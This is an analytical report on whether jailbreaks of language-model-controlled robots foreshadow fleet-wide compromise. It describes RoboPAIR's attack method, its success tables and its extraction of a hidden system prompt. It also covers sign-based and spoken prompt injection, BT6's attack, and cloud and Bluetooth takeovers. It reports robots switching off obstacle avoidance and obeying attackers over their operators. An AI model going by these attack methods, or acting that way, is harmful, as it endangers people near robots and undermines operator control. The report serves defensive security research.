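# Robot Fleets, Humanoid Deployment and the Case for Treating Robot Jailbreaks as an Early Warning

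## How connected robots are controlled, and what is being forecast

A connected robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, moves under software control and exchanges data with its maker's or operator's servers while it works. Delivery carts, robot vacuum cleaners, four-legged inspection robots and humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape) can all be connected robots. For most of the history of robotics, engineers programmed robots' behavior in advance. Since the early 2020s, developers have increasingly controlled robots with foundation models, which are large models that companies train on broad data and reuse, often with further training, in many products. People can now instruct a robot in ordinary speech, but a cleverly worded request can sometimes defeat its safeguards, as it can a chatbot's. A robot jailbreak is an input that makes a robot's language-based model carry out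 an act its safeguards should block.

Researchers have demonstrated jailbreaks mostly on individual robots. Some expect a larger problem later, when many robots run the same model and get updates from the same company, and could therefore fail together. How plausible this is depends on how robots turn words into motion and how much they have in common.

### From a spoken instruction to the motors

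*Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's account of the software that runs its humanoids, includes the instruction "Carry the bowls to the counter". A microphone picks up the words, and speech software usually turns them into text. Developers use two main designs for the steps that follow.

In one, a language model serves as a planner that turns the instruction into a list of steps or function calls for the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on Google's robot models, describes a test of this design on a two-armed robot. Engineers gave the model a description of the available functions, which could move a gripper to a given position, open or close it, and read out the robot's state. The model received camera images, wrote code that called those functions, received the results and wrote more code. Without any training on robot movements, the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash completed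 27 percent of the simulated tasks, and a version with extra training in spatial reasoning completed 53 percent.

The other design uses a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Helix 02 uses this design, with three layers that run at different speeds. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes a goal to System 1 as numbers that no person could read as a plan. System 1 combines the goal with camera, touch and joint readings to compute target positions for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, a small network that Figure trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, converts those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright.

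*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots with foundation models, describes the path from instruction to motor command as a series of functions. The instruction is u, the sensor reports so far are o and the state of the robot's body is x. Slightly simplified, the plan is p = G(u, o), the action is a = Π(o, p) and the motor command is c = K(a, x). A planner supplies G, while a VLA covers both G and Π. The instruction u enters only at the first step, so the motion controller K receives the action and the state of the body but no information about who asked for the action or why. Such a controller can keep the robot from falling over or bending a joint too far, but it will also carry out a dangerous errand.

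The decision to refuse therefore rests largely on the language-based model or on checks that engineers build around it. But *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text filter cannot verify whether an action stays within the limits of the robot's body and surroundings, so an instruction with no harmful words may still produce a hazardous movement.

### What runs on the robot and what runs in the cloud

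A model with several billion parameters needs more computing power than a robot with a battery and a weight limit can easily carry. The model can run in a data centre instead, but *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) explains that the network adds delay and sometimes loses data, and that the reply describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) observe in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* that a humanoid must keep balancing when its connection drops, and that one late control update can make it fall. Planning, learning and model updates can tolerate the delay of using a server.

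Makers differ in how much of the control system they run on the robot itself. Google's 2025 VLA kept its main part in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot's own computer. The cloud part answered in under 160 milliseconds and the whole loop took about 250, but each reply contained several movements, so the robot could still act 50 times a second. Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, ran entirely on the robot, with a 7-billion-parameter model updating the goal seven to nine times a second and an 80-million-parameter model driving the upper body. According to The Robot Report, the movement model in 1X's home humanoid NEO ran on the onboard processor, while a language model elsewhere handled voice control. Google DeepMind (2026) now offers developers a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 through Google's online services, and a VLA that runs on the robot. Google DeepMind's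 *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* presents the VLA as suited to machines that must work without an internet connection.

When a robot runs its model onboard, the cloud no longer controls it from moment to moment. The maker still influences how the robot behaves, because the maker supplied the model and will probably supply its replacement.

### Three ways to take over the motors

A jailbreak requires access only to the robot's inputs, which an attacker can get by speaking to the robot, typing to it or putting something in front of its cameras. RoboPAIR, the method that Gong and colleagues credit with the first jailbreaks of a commercially deployed robot, did not need access to the model's internals. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies jailbreaks as attacks made during use, in which the attacker manipulates the model's inputs without changing its parameters.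 It contrasts them with backdoors, which are behaviours hidden in a model or program that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker has to plant a backdoor beforehand, for instance by corrupting the training data.

To succeed on a robot, an attack must produce output that the machine can execute, not just an offensive answer. Gong and colleagues list among the known weaknesses that a system may refuse verbally and still perform the unsafe act. It is also not always obvious which acts the safeguards should refuse. Ma and colleagues stress that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. For example, swinging a full kettle round to the table is ordinary unless a child is standing there. Experimenters therefore set their own criteria for harm, so attack success rates (the share of attempts that produced the harmful behaviour) can seldom be compared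 directly across studies.

An attacker can bypass the language model by breaking into the robot's operating system or its middleware, the software that carries messages between the robot's programs, and sending commands to the motors from there. This requires a network connection, a radio link within range or physical access to the robot, plus a software flaw or a missing password. Gong and colleagues cite a study by DeMarinis and colleagues that found robot control systems on the public internet, often without any authentication. Those robots needed access controls, which better training of a language model would not have provided.

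An attacker can also control robots by stealing a cloud credential, such as a password or access key that the maker's service accepts as proof of identity. The thief does not need to be near a robot or find a flaw in one, because the service forwards the thief's commands as though they came from the owner or an employee. The maker can respond by revoking the credential and limiting what any single credential can do.

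An observer could not tell these attacks apart by watching the robot's arm, and fixing the wrong part of the system does little good. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a monitor on the robot's movements blocks an unsafe motion, but the corrupted planner or outside service behind it keeps issuing unsafe commands in later tasks. They also consider the defences against jailbreaks thin. Developers often adapted these defences from text chatbots, and the usual tests mostly check whether the model's answer looks safe, rather than what the robot then does.

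### What a fleet shares

A fleet is a group of robots from one maker or operator that share software, accounts or a control service. Nguyen and colleagues imagine hundreds of robots at a single factory, and many more under one service provider across homes and workplaces.

The most discussed thing that such robots share is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. When Figure had two humanoids put away groceries together, both ran identical weights. Robots from different makers, with very different bodies, may also depend on the same base model. Google DeepMind says that On-Device 2 adapts to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples, and The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes ER 2 steering Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Copies of a model can diverge, however, because customers retrain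 them. Nguyen and colleagues also note that differences in body, sensors and hardware limit how directly a learned skill passes from one humanoid to another. These differences might limit an attack as well.

Robots of one product line also tend to share firmware, the low-level software that runs sensors, radios and motors. Accounts link owners and staff to the maker's service. An update service delivers over-the-air updates, which are new software or model weights that the maker sends to robots through a network. A typical update went out in November 2026 to Bumi, a small humanoid from Noetix Robotics. According to Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026), it let owners start audio programmes by voice, silence the robot's voice responses from a phone, and program motions in the cloud for several Bumis at once. The last feature means that one user can now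 move a group of robots from one place. Buyers expect such updates. 1X's *NEO Home Robot*, for example, promises a machine that "grows in abilities with every software update".

A shared cause of failure changes the pattern of failures even when the average stays the same. Suppose an operator has 10,000 robots, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a given year. If the failures are independent, the operator should expect about ten a year, and more than thirty would be extraordinary. If they all depend on one shared cause, the average is still ten, but most years have no failures and about one year in a thousand has 10,000. This second pattern is correlated compromise, in which many robots are compromised through one shared cause.

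It could happen in three ways. The first is through a shared weakness, a flaw present in every robot of a kind, though an attacker must still reach each robot separately. For example, wording that gets one hotel's cleaning robot to block a fire door may work on every robot of that model, but somebody has to say it to each of them. The second is through a shared channel, a cloud service, credential or update system through which one action reaches many robots. An intruder in a maker's update system, for example, could send altered firmware to every customer in one night. *SoK* (2025), an earlier review of humanoid security with the same short title as Gong and colleagues' survey, raises this possibility for humanoids if their maker loses control of the automated system that builds and releases its software.

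The remaining route is robot-to-robot spread, in which a compromised robot compromises others without further action by the attacker. For example, if the robots in a warehouse team have planners that exchange messages, one hijacked robot might send its partners instructions that they then act on. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) reports this kind of spread in teams controlled by language models.

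### The forecast as a chain of conditions

The forecast is that attacks now confined to single robots could one day make a large fleet cause harm. Jailbreaks could do this only if six conditions were met at about the same time.

1. Robots become numerous, in the hundreds of thousands or millions, against the 38,000 or so humanoids that makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026 by the Counterpoint Research count in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.
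2. Many of them share a model, or models similar enough to share its faults.
3. An attack works on all of them, or on most. Where the robots differ, this is a question of transfer: the success of an attack built on one model or robot against a different one.
4. The attacker can deliver it to many robots at once.
5. The robots can do serious harm, which depends on their strength, their tools and who is nearby.
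6. Fixes come too late. The attack does its damage before the maker has noticed it, prepared a repair and got the repair onto the robots.

Calling the laboratory jailbreaks an early warning means claiming that safeguards already fail on physical machines and that the missing conditions in this chain are on their way. That claim is compatible with thinking that the robots now on sale are too few and too feeble to do much damage. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue for policy action on similar grounds in *Embodied AI*. They write that commercial robots have inherited the jailbreak weaknesses of language models, and that rapid growth in capability and deployment will make the potential harms more severe and the need to address them more urgent. A sceptic can accept all the experimental results and still reject the forecast if at least one condition looks unlikely to hold alongside the others.

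It may be unlikely that all six conditions hold, even if each is likely. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all six hold is about 26 percent. At 50 percent each, it is below 2 percent. These figures are only illustrations. Estimating the six chances separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because some of the conditions have common causes. For example, the economies of scale that would make robots numerous also favour a single model and a single update service. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and a few hundred strong robots in one hospital group might matter more than a million toys.

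Conditions two and three apply only to the jailbreak version of the forecast. An intruder who controls the update service can replace the robots' models, and so does not need a flaw common to all of them. Even resistance to every published jailbreak would not protect a robot against that intruder.

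## The view that robot jailbreaks are an early warning

Alexander Robey led the best-known robot jailbreak experiments at the University of Pennsylvania. He presents them as a warning more about later robots than about the ones he attacked. *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, his blog post on the results, calls jailbreaking robots "alarmingly easy". Robey also concedes there that the robots did not yet pose a truly catastrophic risk. They lacked the awareness and reasoning to carry out a harmful act without careful prompting, and an attacker needed physical access to the two real robots in the study.

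Robey still wants researchers to attack robots as early as possible. "Designing robust defenses requires identifying strong attacks," he writes, citing earlier work on machine learning. In the 2010s researchers found ways to fool image-recognition systems, and the best defences were based on those attacks. Developers later built defences for chatbots from collections of successful jailbreaks. Robey hopes robotics will follow the same course and that defences will be ready before robots can do real harm.

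Perlo, Robey, Fazl Barez, Luciano Floridi and Jakob Mökander make a similar case to governments. They think robotics could have a "ChatGPT moment", with sharp jumps in capability and deployment, and that policymakers may first notice the risks because of a threat that makes headlines. Legislators who ignore existing rules could make matters worse, since the EU's AI Act and its machinery regulations already overlap confusingly for robots. In *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), Barez asks for robots to have a safety framework "already up and running before they arrive" in hospital wards and homes.

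Robey and Barez have each made this case more than once, so it matters what the experiments found and whether other teams have found anything similar.

### The RoboPAIR experiment

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) adapts a chatbot attack named PAIR, which uses three language models. An attacker model writes a request and sends it to the target model. A judge model scores the target's reply from one (harmless) to ten (a complete jailbreak), and the attacker uses that score to write a better request. This repeats until the score reaches a threshold or a set number of rounds has passed.

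PAIR did poorly on robots. Its requests tended to produce stories and tutorials instead of the actions the researchers wanted, and the code it obtained often called functions that the robot did not have. RoboPAIR, the adapted version, gives the attacker model a description of the robot's functions and some examples of harmful acts, and instructs the judge to consider code. It also adds a syntax checker, another model that scores each reply from one to ten on whether the robot could run it.

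The search stops when a request's scores from the judge and the syntax checker both reach their thresholds. The researchers set both thresholds at ten, allowed ten rounds and used GPT-4 for the attacker, the judge and the checker. When no request met both thresholds, they used the one with the highest score. RoboPAIR's success rates therefore measure how often the best request from a short search works, which is a more generous measure than how often a first attempt works. The requests are ordinary sentences, unlike the strings of random-looking characters used in some chatbot attacks, which would be hard to read aloud to a robot that takes only voice commands.

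The researchers attacked three systems and assumed different access to each:

- **Dolphins**, an open-source driving model from NVIDIA, takes a short video and a written question and replies in text. Its weights are public, so an attacker can inspect everything. The researchers used seven video clips and asked for plans to do such things as hit pedestrians on a crossing, drive off a bridge or run a red light.
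- **The Jackal**, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, had a GPT-4o planner that took typed instructions. The researchers knew the system's design and the planner's standing instructions, but they could not alter the sensors or get round the functions through which the planner moved the robot.
- **The Unitree Go2**, a robot dog on sale for as little as $3,500, passed its owner's spoken requests to GPT-3.5. The researchers had no inside access. They first got the model to recite its hidden instructions, which listed the robot's functions, and then ran the search on OpenAI's models with those instructions in place. Finally, they read the resulting requests aloud into the robot's phone app.

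The researchers tested the Jackal and the Go2 on the same seven tasks: finding the most harmful place for a bomb (or, for the Go2, delivering one), blocking an emergency exit, looking for weapons, knocking shelves onto a person, entering a forbidden zone, spying on people in the room, and colliding with someone. They tried each method five times on each task, or 35 trials per method on each robot. Two human experts checked the jailbreaks.

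*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* compared RoboPAIR with four simpler methods: asking directly; asking again after the refusal for the same movements, with fewer details about the purpose; putting the direct request in a fixed, handwritten wrapper; and using the original PAIR.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Second request with fewer details | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
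| Fixed wrapper | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| PAIR | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The researchers could not be certain which model the Go2 used, since their main evidence was the robot's own answer when asked, so they also ran the search against GPT-4. RoboPAIR again succeeded 35 times out of 35, while PAIR's successes fell to 13.

The second row of the table is more worrying than RoboPAIR's perfect scores, which attracted the attention. Across the three systems, asking again with less explanation worked in 101 of 105 trials. Robey and colleagues wonder whether anyone needs an automated attack, and conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". They explain that harm depends on context, as with the kettle near a child. A model that has learned to refuse alarming words may therefore still fail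 to recognise a dangerous situation.

A further test on the Go2 used the 24 functions listed in the robot's hidden instructions, such as walking, lying down and taking a picture. None was dangerous by itself, but the researchers could combine them to carry out all seven harmful tasks, and requests that spelled out the combination in code succeeded every time. The same technique made the language model turn off obstacle avoidance, a safeguard that might seem separate from the model, and the robot would then walk into whatever stood in its path.

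The success rates measure different things in each column. A success on Dolphins was a written plan that would have been dangerous if a vehicle had followed it, and no vehicle did. The Go2 had to perform the requested movement, though in the bomb task that meant a short walk with no bomb. In the Jackal's published example, the robot inspected its surroundings and then named a person as the best target. The sample is also small, with seven tasks repeated five times each. Repeats of the same task are not independent, and even if all 35 trials had been, a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of about 92 percent. Neither point makes the results much less worrying, because a true rate of 80 or 90 percent would be nearly as bad.

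### What later tests found on newer models

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so RoboPAIR's percentages are a poor guide to robots on sale in late 2026. In the RoboPAIR experiments, the attacker instructed the robot through its normal channel, as an owner would. Much of the later research instead uses prompt injection, in which the attacker puts an instruction into something the model should treat only as information, such as a sign in view of the camera. This means someone other than the user can attack the robot. An injection that produces a harmful act still counts as a robot jailbreak.

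Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and their team tested attacks on robots that use misleading text on signs and other objects. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) presents their work as the first academic study of such attacks. Their method, CHAI, searches systematically for wording that changes the decisions of a model that reads images and language together. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026) reprints the abstract. The team tried CHAI on drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, and on a small robotic car in the real world. This matters for the fleet forecast because a sign stays in place, so every vehicle that reads it receives the same instruction, although the attack may not transfer to vehicles that run different models.

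The demonstration closest to RoboPAIR took place in August 2026 at Black Hat USA, a large security conference, where a team named BT6 presented an attack it called "kinetic prompt injection". The team used the same kind of robot dog, a Go2, but with two of Google's models for reasoning about the physical world, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the attack needed only the robot's standard camera and microphone. BT6 did not break into the motion controller, steal credentials or change the firmware.

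In one experiment, people spoke near the robot, and the model took their words as part of its context and could then choose more aggressive behaviour. The team compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the speech, and tried a similar approach through the camera. In another demonstration, a printed code contained an instruction to run up to a person of a certain description and jump. The article's headline, which translates roughly as "A hack? No, they just talked, and the Unitree robot dog attacked a person", goes further than its text. Antipov says the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code, but he does not describe it striking anyone or say how many attempts were made or how many succeeded.

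BT6 sorted the failures by who ends up in control. In some, an outside instruction made the robot move in ways that went against its task or safety rules. In others, the robot took commands from the attacker's context instead of the operator, or it ignored, delayed or reinterpreted what the operator said next. That last kind is troubling for anyone who relies on a spoken order to stop the robot. The team also examined the Go2's firmware and found a built-in skill for attacking people, a command that disables obstacle avoidance, and several conventional security flaws, including a way to forge messages during wireless updates.

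In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported using prompt injection against the AI agent in a Unitree robot to run their own code with full administrator rights. An attacker with those rights no longer needs to persuade the model. They also described a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet. These two results come closer than the other tests here to linking a jailbreak to a fleet, but the access to other robots came from a conventional cloud flaw rather than from the jailbreak.

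Barez also describes recent tests with American colleagues, in which a range of robots refused plainly malicious commands but complied when the request was phrased as film dialogue. He names no models and gives no success rates. The tests closely resemble RoboPAIR, including the use of a commercial robot dog and a search for the best place to put a bomb, so they should probably not count as additional evidence.

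RoboPAIR's results are hard to dismiss as peculiar to 2024, because other teams have since redirected robots that use different and more recent models, sometimes without the access an owner has. This newer work does not show whether robots have become harder to jailbreak, because none of these teams repeated RoboPAIR's tasks on current models. Their demonstrations would look much the same even if a developer had halved the success rate since 2024.

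### Recorded Future's forecast

The boldest prediction comes from Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about cyber threats. In May 2026, its report *Hacking Embodied AI* called it "almost certain" that a major cyber-physical incident involving AI-controlled robots will occur in the next decade. The remedies it recommends include the company's own products, which is a reason to examine what would make the forecast come true, though not to reject it.

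A single incident would be enough to fulfil Recorded Future's "almost certain" forecast. The company gives three examples: a long shutdown at a factory that depends on robots, a legal crisis after a hijacked robot injures somebody, and a prominent case of espionage by a robot inside a secret facility. The last two could each involve just one machine. Each additional kind of qualifying incident makes this forecast more likely to come true, whereas the fleet forecast requires six conditions to hold together. To use invented figures, if each of three independent kinds of incident had a 60 percent chance of happening within ten years, the chance of at least one would be about 94 percent. Recorded Future offers no such calculation, but someone could accept "almost certain" on this reasoning and still think a mass compromise very unlikely.

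Jailbreaks are also a small part of the company's evidence. The company cites the CHAI study and a demonstration in Shanghai that used voice commands as well as short-range radio. Most of the rest concerns Bluetooth flaws, exposed cloud services and robots that sent sensor data to servers abroad, none of which required jailbreaking a language model. The report describes one real incident as an early indicator. A remote hacker made Ecovacs robot vacuums shout obscenities and racial slurs, also without needing to jailbreak a language model.

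In its imagined scenario, a munitions manufacturer buys 100 humanoids of the same model. Someone within Bluetooth range orders one of them into a restricted area, and the order spreads to every robot within ten metres. Nobody is hurt. Investigators confirm that the flaw was real and that all the robots had been sending data abroad, so the company withdraws all 100. The factory closes for weeks, and the government customer cancels its contracts.

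Most of the loss in this story comes from the withdrawal, not from anything the robots did. A business whose robots are all alike may have to stop them all once it learns that one is unsafe. A well-publicised jailbreak could have the same effect if the owner couldn't quickly rule out the same fault in the others. The whole fleet would then be out of service even though the attacker had reached only one robot.

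### The argument from one robot to a fleet

None of these jailbreaks compromised a fleet, so the forecast needs an argument that goes beyond the experiments. Its supporters seldom set that argument out step by step, but a fair reconstruction has four premises.

1. **The weakness comes with the model.** A robot that takes instructions through a foundation model can be jailbroken much as the model itself can. *The experiments support this.*
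2. **Makers reuse models.** The same few models, or close relatives of them, control many robots. *This describes current practice, and the experiments illustrate it without testing it.*
3. **Numbers grow.** Robots that work this way become common in homes, workplaces and public places. *This is a forecast.*
4. **Designs become fixed before anyone tests them properly.** By the time a serious flaw comes to light, removing it is slow and expensive. *This is a forecast with some precedent.*

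If all four premises are true, large numbers of robots will one day share a weakness that researchers already know about and makers cannot quickly remove. That would be a good reason to act early. But the premises alone do not predict a correlated compromise, because they include no way to attack many robots at once. The argument would have to add one, either a sign beside a busy road, which would reach several robots, or a cloud flaw like the one in Unitree's service, which could expose them all.

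The experimental support for the premise about models is fairly broad. RoboPAIR worked on a driving model, a wheeled robot and a robot dog, and later teams redirected robots that used another developer's models. The inheritance that Perlo and colleagues describe seems a good explanation for attacks that present a harmful request as fiction, and better training of the underlying model should help against those. Inheritance explains less about the second requests that worked in 101 of 105 trials. In those cases the model could not predict what an ordinary movement would do in a particular room, and a model could become very hard to trick in conversation and still lack that ability.

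Robey and colleagues also doubt that robot makers can repair the weakness themselves. Most rent a proprietary model through an online service and cannot retrain it, and the model's developer may see little reason to retrain it for one company's robot. Some stronger defences may also need more computing power than a robot carries. Their 2024 assessment concerned planners, and RoboPAIR tested no vision-language-action models (VLAs). Perlo and colleagues expect VLAs to make the problem worse, though this is a separate claim that needs its own experiments. They think an attacker might arrange a scene that leads to dangerous movements and that defences built for text or images alone would miss.

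Reuse of models is easy to observe. Two of the three systems in the RoboPAIR study relied on OpenAI's models, and BT6 ran a Chinese robot dog on Google's. Whether shared models lead to shared failures depends on whether requests that jailbreak one system also work on another. The Go2 experiment provides a small example. The researchers developed their requests on OpenAI's service and then used them successfully on the robot. However, they had access to the robot's hidden instructions, and they did not try the same requests on other makers' robots.

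The early-warning view assumes that robots will become numerous, which jailbreak experiments cannot show. Recorded Future points to shrinking workforces and falling production costs, and cites a Bank of America estimate that as many as three billion humanoids could be in operation by 2060. A forecast that far ahead is weak evidence, but the early-warning view would hold with only a few million robots near people.

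The claim about designs makes the warning urgent, because makers could reasonably wait if they could correct everything later at little cost. Recorded Future worries that deployment "locks in insecure architectures at scale", and expects competition on price to push security aside. There is also a gap in expertise. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* quotes George Pappas, one of RoboPAIR's authors, on how different communities have traditionally studied jailbreaking and robot control. A company can therefore employ excellent roboticists but nobody who would think to try a jailbreak before the product goes on sale.

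The record on conventional security flaws gives this view some support. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2017 project in which the security firm assessed more than a dozen robots from several makers and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. In September 2025 other researchers disclosed the Bluetooth flaw that gave an attacker complete control of four Unitree models, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. After eight years of public warnings, a major maker was evidently still selling robots with a basic security flaw.

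Language models may be different, because a maker can replace one with an update, which it can't do with a motor or a missing brake. Lasting damage is more likely to come from decisions about how the parts fit together. On the Go2, somebody decided to let the language model switch off obstacle avoidance. Barez asks for the opposite, "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Engineers can include these cheaply when they design a robot, but a brake that needs its own sensors or wiring would be difficult to add to 100,000 machines already in people's homes.

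## The view that laboratory jailbreaks say little about fleets

There are two main reasons to doubt that experiments like RoboPAIR are a warning about fleets. One is that laboratory conditions exaggerate the danger of the attacks, so robots at work are safer than the success rates suggest. The other is that connected robots are in real danger, but mainly from missing passwords and carelessly secured cloud services, which better safety training for a language model would not fix.

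### How laboratory conditions could inflate the danger

In many experiments the attacker already commands the robot. The RoboPAIR prompts, for example, reached the Go2 through its owner's phone app. An owner who wants to frighten somebody with a robot dog can steer it by hand and does not need a jailbreak. This matters even more for fleets, because if ten thousand people each own a robot, each of them can misuse only their own.

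The harmful act is also often staged. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a 2026 demonstration at a Taiwanese security conference by VicOne, which sells security for vehicles and robots. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog's VLA to strike a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart sign when it saw a smiling woman. When they held a flyer with words about combat in large bold type in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists. According to the article's headline, a single flyer can make a robot attack with punches. But the researchers supplied the picture and the flyer, and the flyer could trigger the fighting pose only because they had trained the dog to make it.

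In other tests, success means only that a model produced a harmful plan or agreed to a harmful request. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* summarises a study of everyday situations, such as helping someone in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. The researchers based the harmful tasks partly on FBI reports of abuse through technology, such as stalking with tracking tags. Every model they tested approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm. But approving a command is different from carrying it out, and a model could refuse most harmful commands and still approve at least one. A hypothetical model that approved one harmful command in twenty would have about a 92 percent chance of approving at least one out of fifty, if its answers were independent.

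Tests like these also leave out the rest of the robot. *SoK*, a 2025 review of humanoid security, covered 89 studies and found that most examined one kind of threat in isolation. Such studies do not include the speed limits, collision sensors and supervisors that might stop a dangerous plan in a factory. *SoK* raises the opposite concern, that isolated tests miss harm that spreads from one part of a robot to another. It also identified no major public cyberattack on humanoids as of August 2025, but few humanoids were at work then, so this is weak evidence for either side.

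Supporters of the early-warning view can answer much of this. A robot is supposed to refuse harmful orders even from people who are entitled to give it ordinary ones. A hospital robot might take requests from patients, visitors and staff, none of whom should be able to use it to harm the others. Some attackers also have no authority to give orders, like the person with the flyer, who only needed to be in front of the camera.

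More recent tests also involve less pretence. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test that Robocurve published in September 2026. Researchers put two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and a robot model, MolmoAct2, in control of real two-armed robots, then repeatedly asked for five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials. A trial without a refusal is not necessarily a completed act, because a robot arm can fail at the job. The researchers also still arranged the hazards and gave the orders, but they tested current models on real robots.

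A written answer can also make a model look safer than it is. In Failure First's *State of Embodied AI Safety March 2026* (2026), half of the responses from VLAs under attack contained a safety disclaimer followed by the requested sequence of actions. None of the 63 responses that the project graded was an outright refusal. A reader might count the disclaimer as a partial success, but a robot that ran the sequence would still carry out the harmful action. Failure First graded only the models' outputs, so its result shows weak refusal but doesn't show that a robot caused injury.

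These replies make a good case that models refuse too rarely, both on real robots and in text. They don't estimate how often a robot at work would hurt someone, or answer the point that each owner can reach only their own machines.

### The case that ordinary flaws are the greater danger

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) defend the second objection in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, complaining that discussion of robot security focuses overwhelmingly on attacks on the model. They examined the Go2, the robot dog that RoboPAIR had jailbroken in every trial, and concluded that the main risks came from the systems around the model. They consider jailbreaks important but only one part of a larger problem.

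The team intercepted the robot's Bluetooth and internet traffic, took apart its phone app, tested the maker's cloud service and probed the hardware. They found ten flaws. The wireless setup used weak encryption and predictable security tokens, and it leaked Wi-Fi passwords. A relay in the phone app accepted forged commands. The cloud service linked robots to accounts in a way that let an attacker hijack an account or cancel the real owner's claim. Anyone with physical access to the robot could copy and alter its firmware through an unprotected development port. The language model applied its safety rules inconsistently across languages.

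The language flaw is a jailbreak. The other nine would remain even if the model behaved exactly as its developer intended.

The ratio of nine flaws to one depends on where the team looked, which was mostly outside the model, so it doesn't measure relative danger. A team that specialised in jailbreaks might have spent the same months on the model and reported the reverse. Huang and colleagues also argue that the weaknesses reflect problems common to other robots, but a study of one product can only suggest this.

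Tests of a robotic lawnmower provide better evidence about fleets. In 2026 IOActive described tests that it ran with the robot-security company Alias Robotics on the lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. An AI agent did most of the testing, starting with only the product's name and access to the robot. People guided it and intervened when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud. The agent found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical.

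Every mower in the fleet contained the same login for the maker's message server. Starting from one mower, the agent reached that server, which still had its default administrator login. There it listed 267 robots connected through this shared channel and confirmed that it could command any of them. It did not have to jailbreak a language model to do so.

IOActive sells security assessments, and three consumer products are not a fair sample of the industry. Still, the company found the same basic faults as in its 2017 project: services that required no login, unencrypted communication and firmware that anyone could replace. The exoskeleton's maker replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". In 2017, finding such faults took some knowledge of robots, but an attacker can now rely on an AI agent for much of that knowledge. This strengthens the case for fixing the ordinary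 flaws first.

### What the new database counts

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives the group's first results, from data up to 16 November.

| What the group counted | Records | Share |
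|---|---|---|
| All records: open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot records: open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required somebody to touch the hardware. Another 229 presumably required the attacker to already have some access to the machine's software, a common middle category in such databases.

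The largest number in the table is weaker evidence about robots than it seems, because only 255 of the records are specific to them. It also includes attacks from within Bluetooth or Wi-Fi range. An attacker who has to stand near each robot can exploit a weakness they share, but can reach no more of them than someone who goes round speaking to them. The 167 flaws that need neither a login nor a mistake by the user are closer to the fleet forecast. Even with those flaws, the attacker may have to find each robot on the network separately, whereas the mower's server listed every mower.

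The repair figures may matter more. The group found confirmed fixes for half of the robot flaws, compared with 90 percent of those in AI software. Some makers may have fixed a flaw without leaving public evidence, so half is a minimum. But the gap is large, and the forecast depends partly on fixes coming too late. The group stresses that the count of 81 flaws in the last row is based on its own analysis of possible effects, not on proven attacks.

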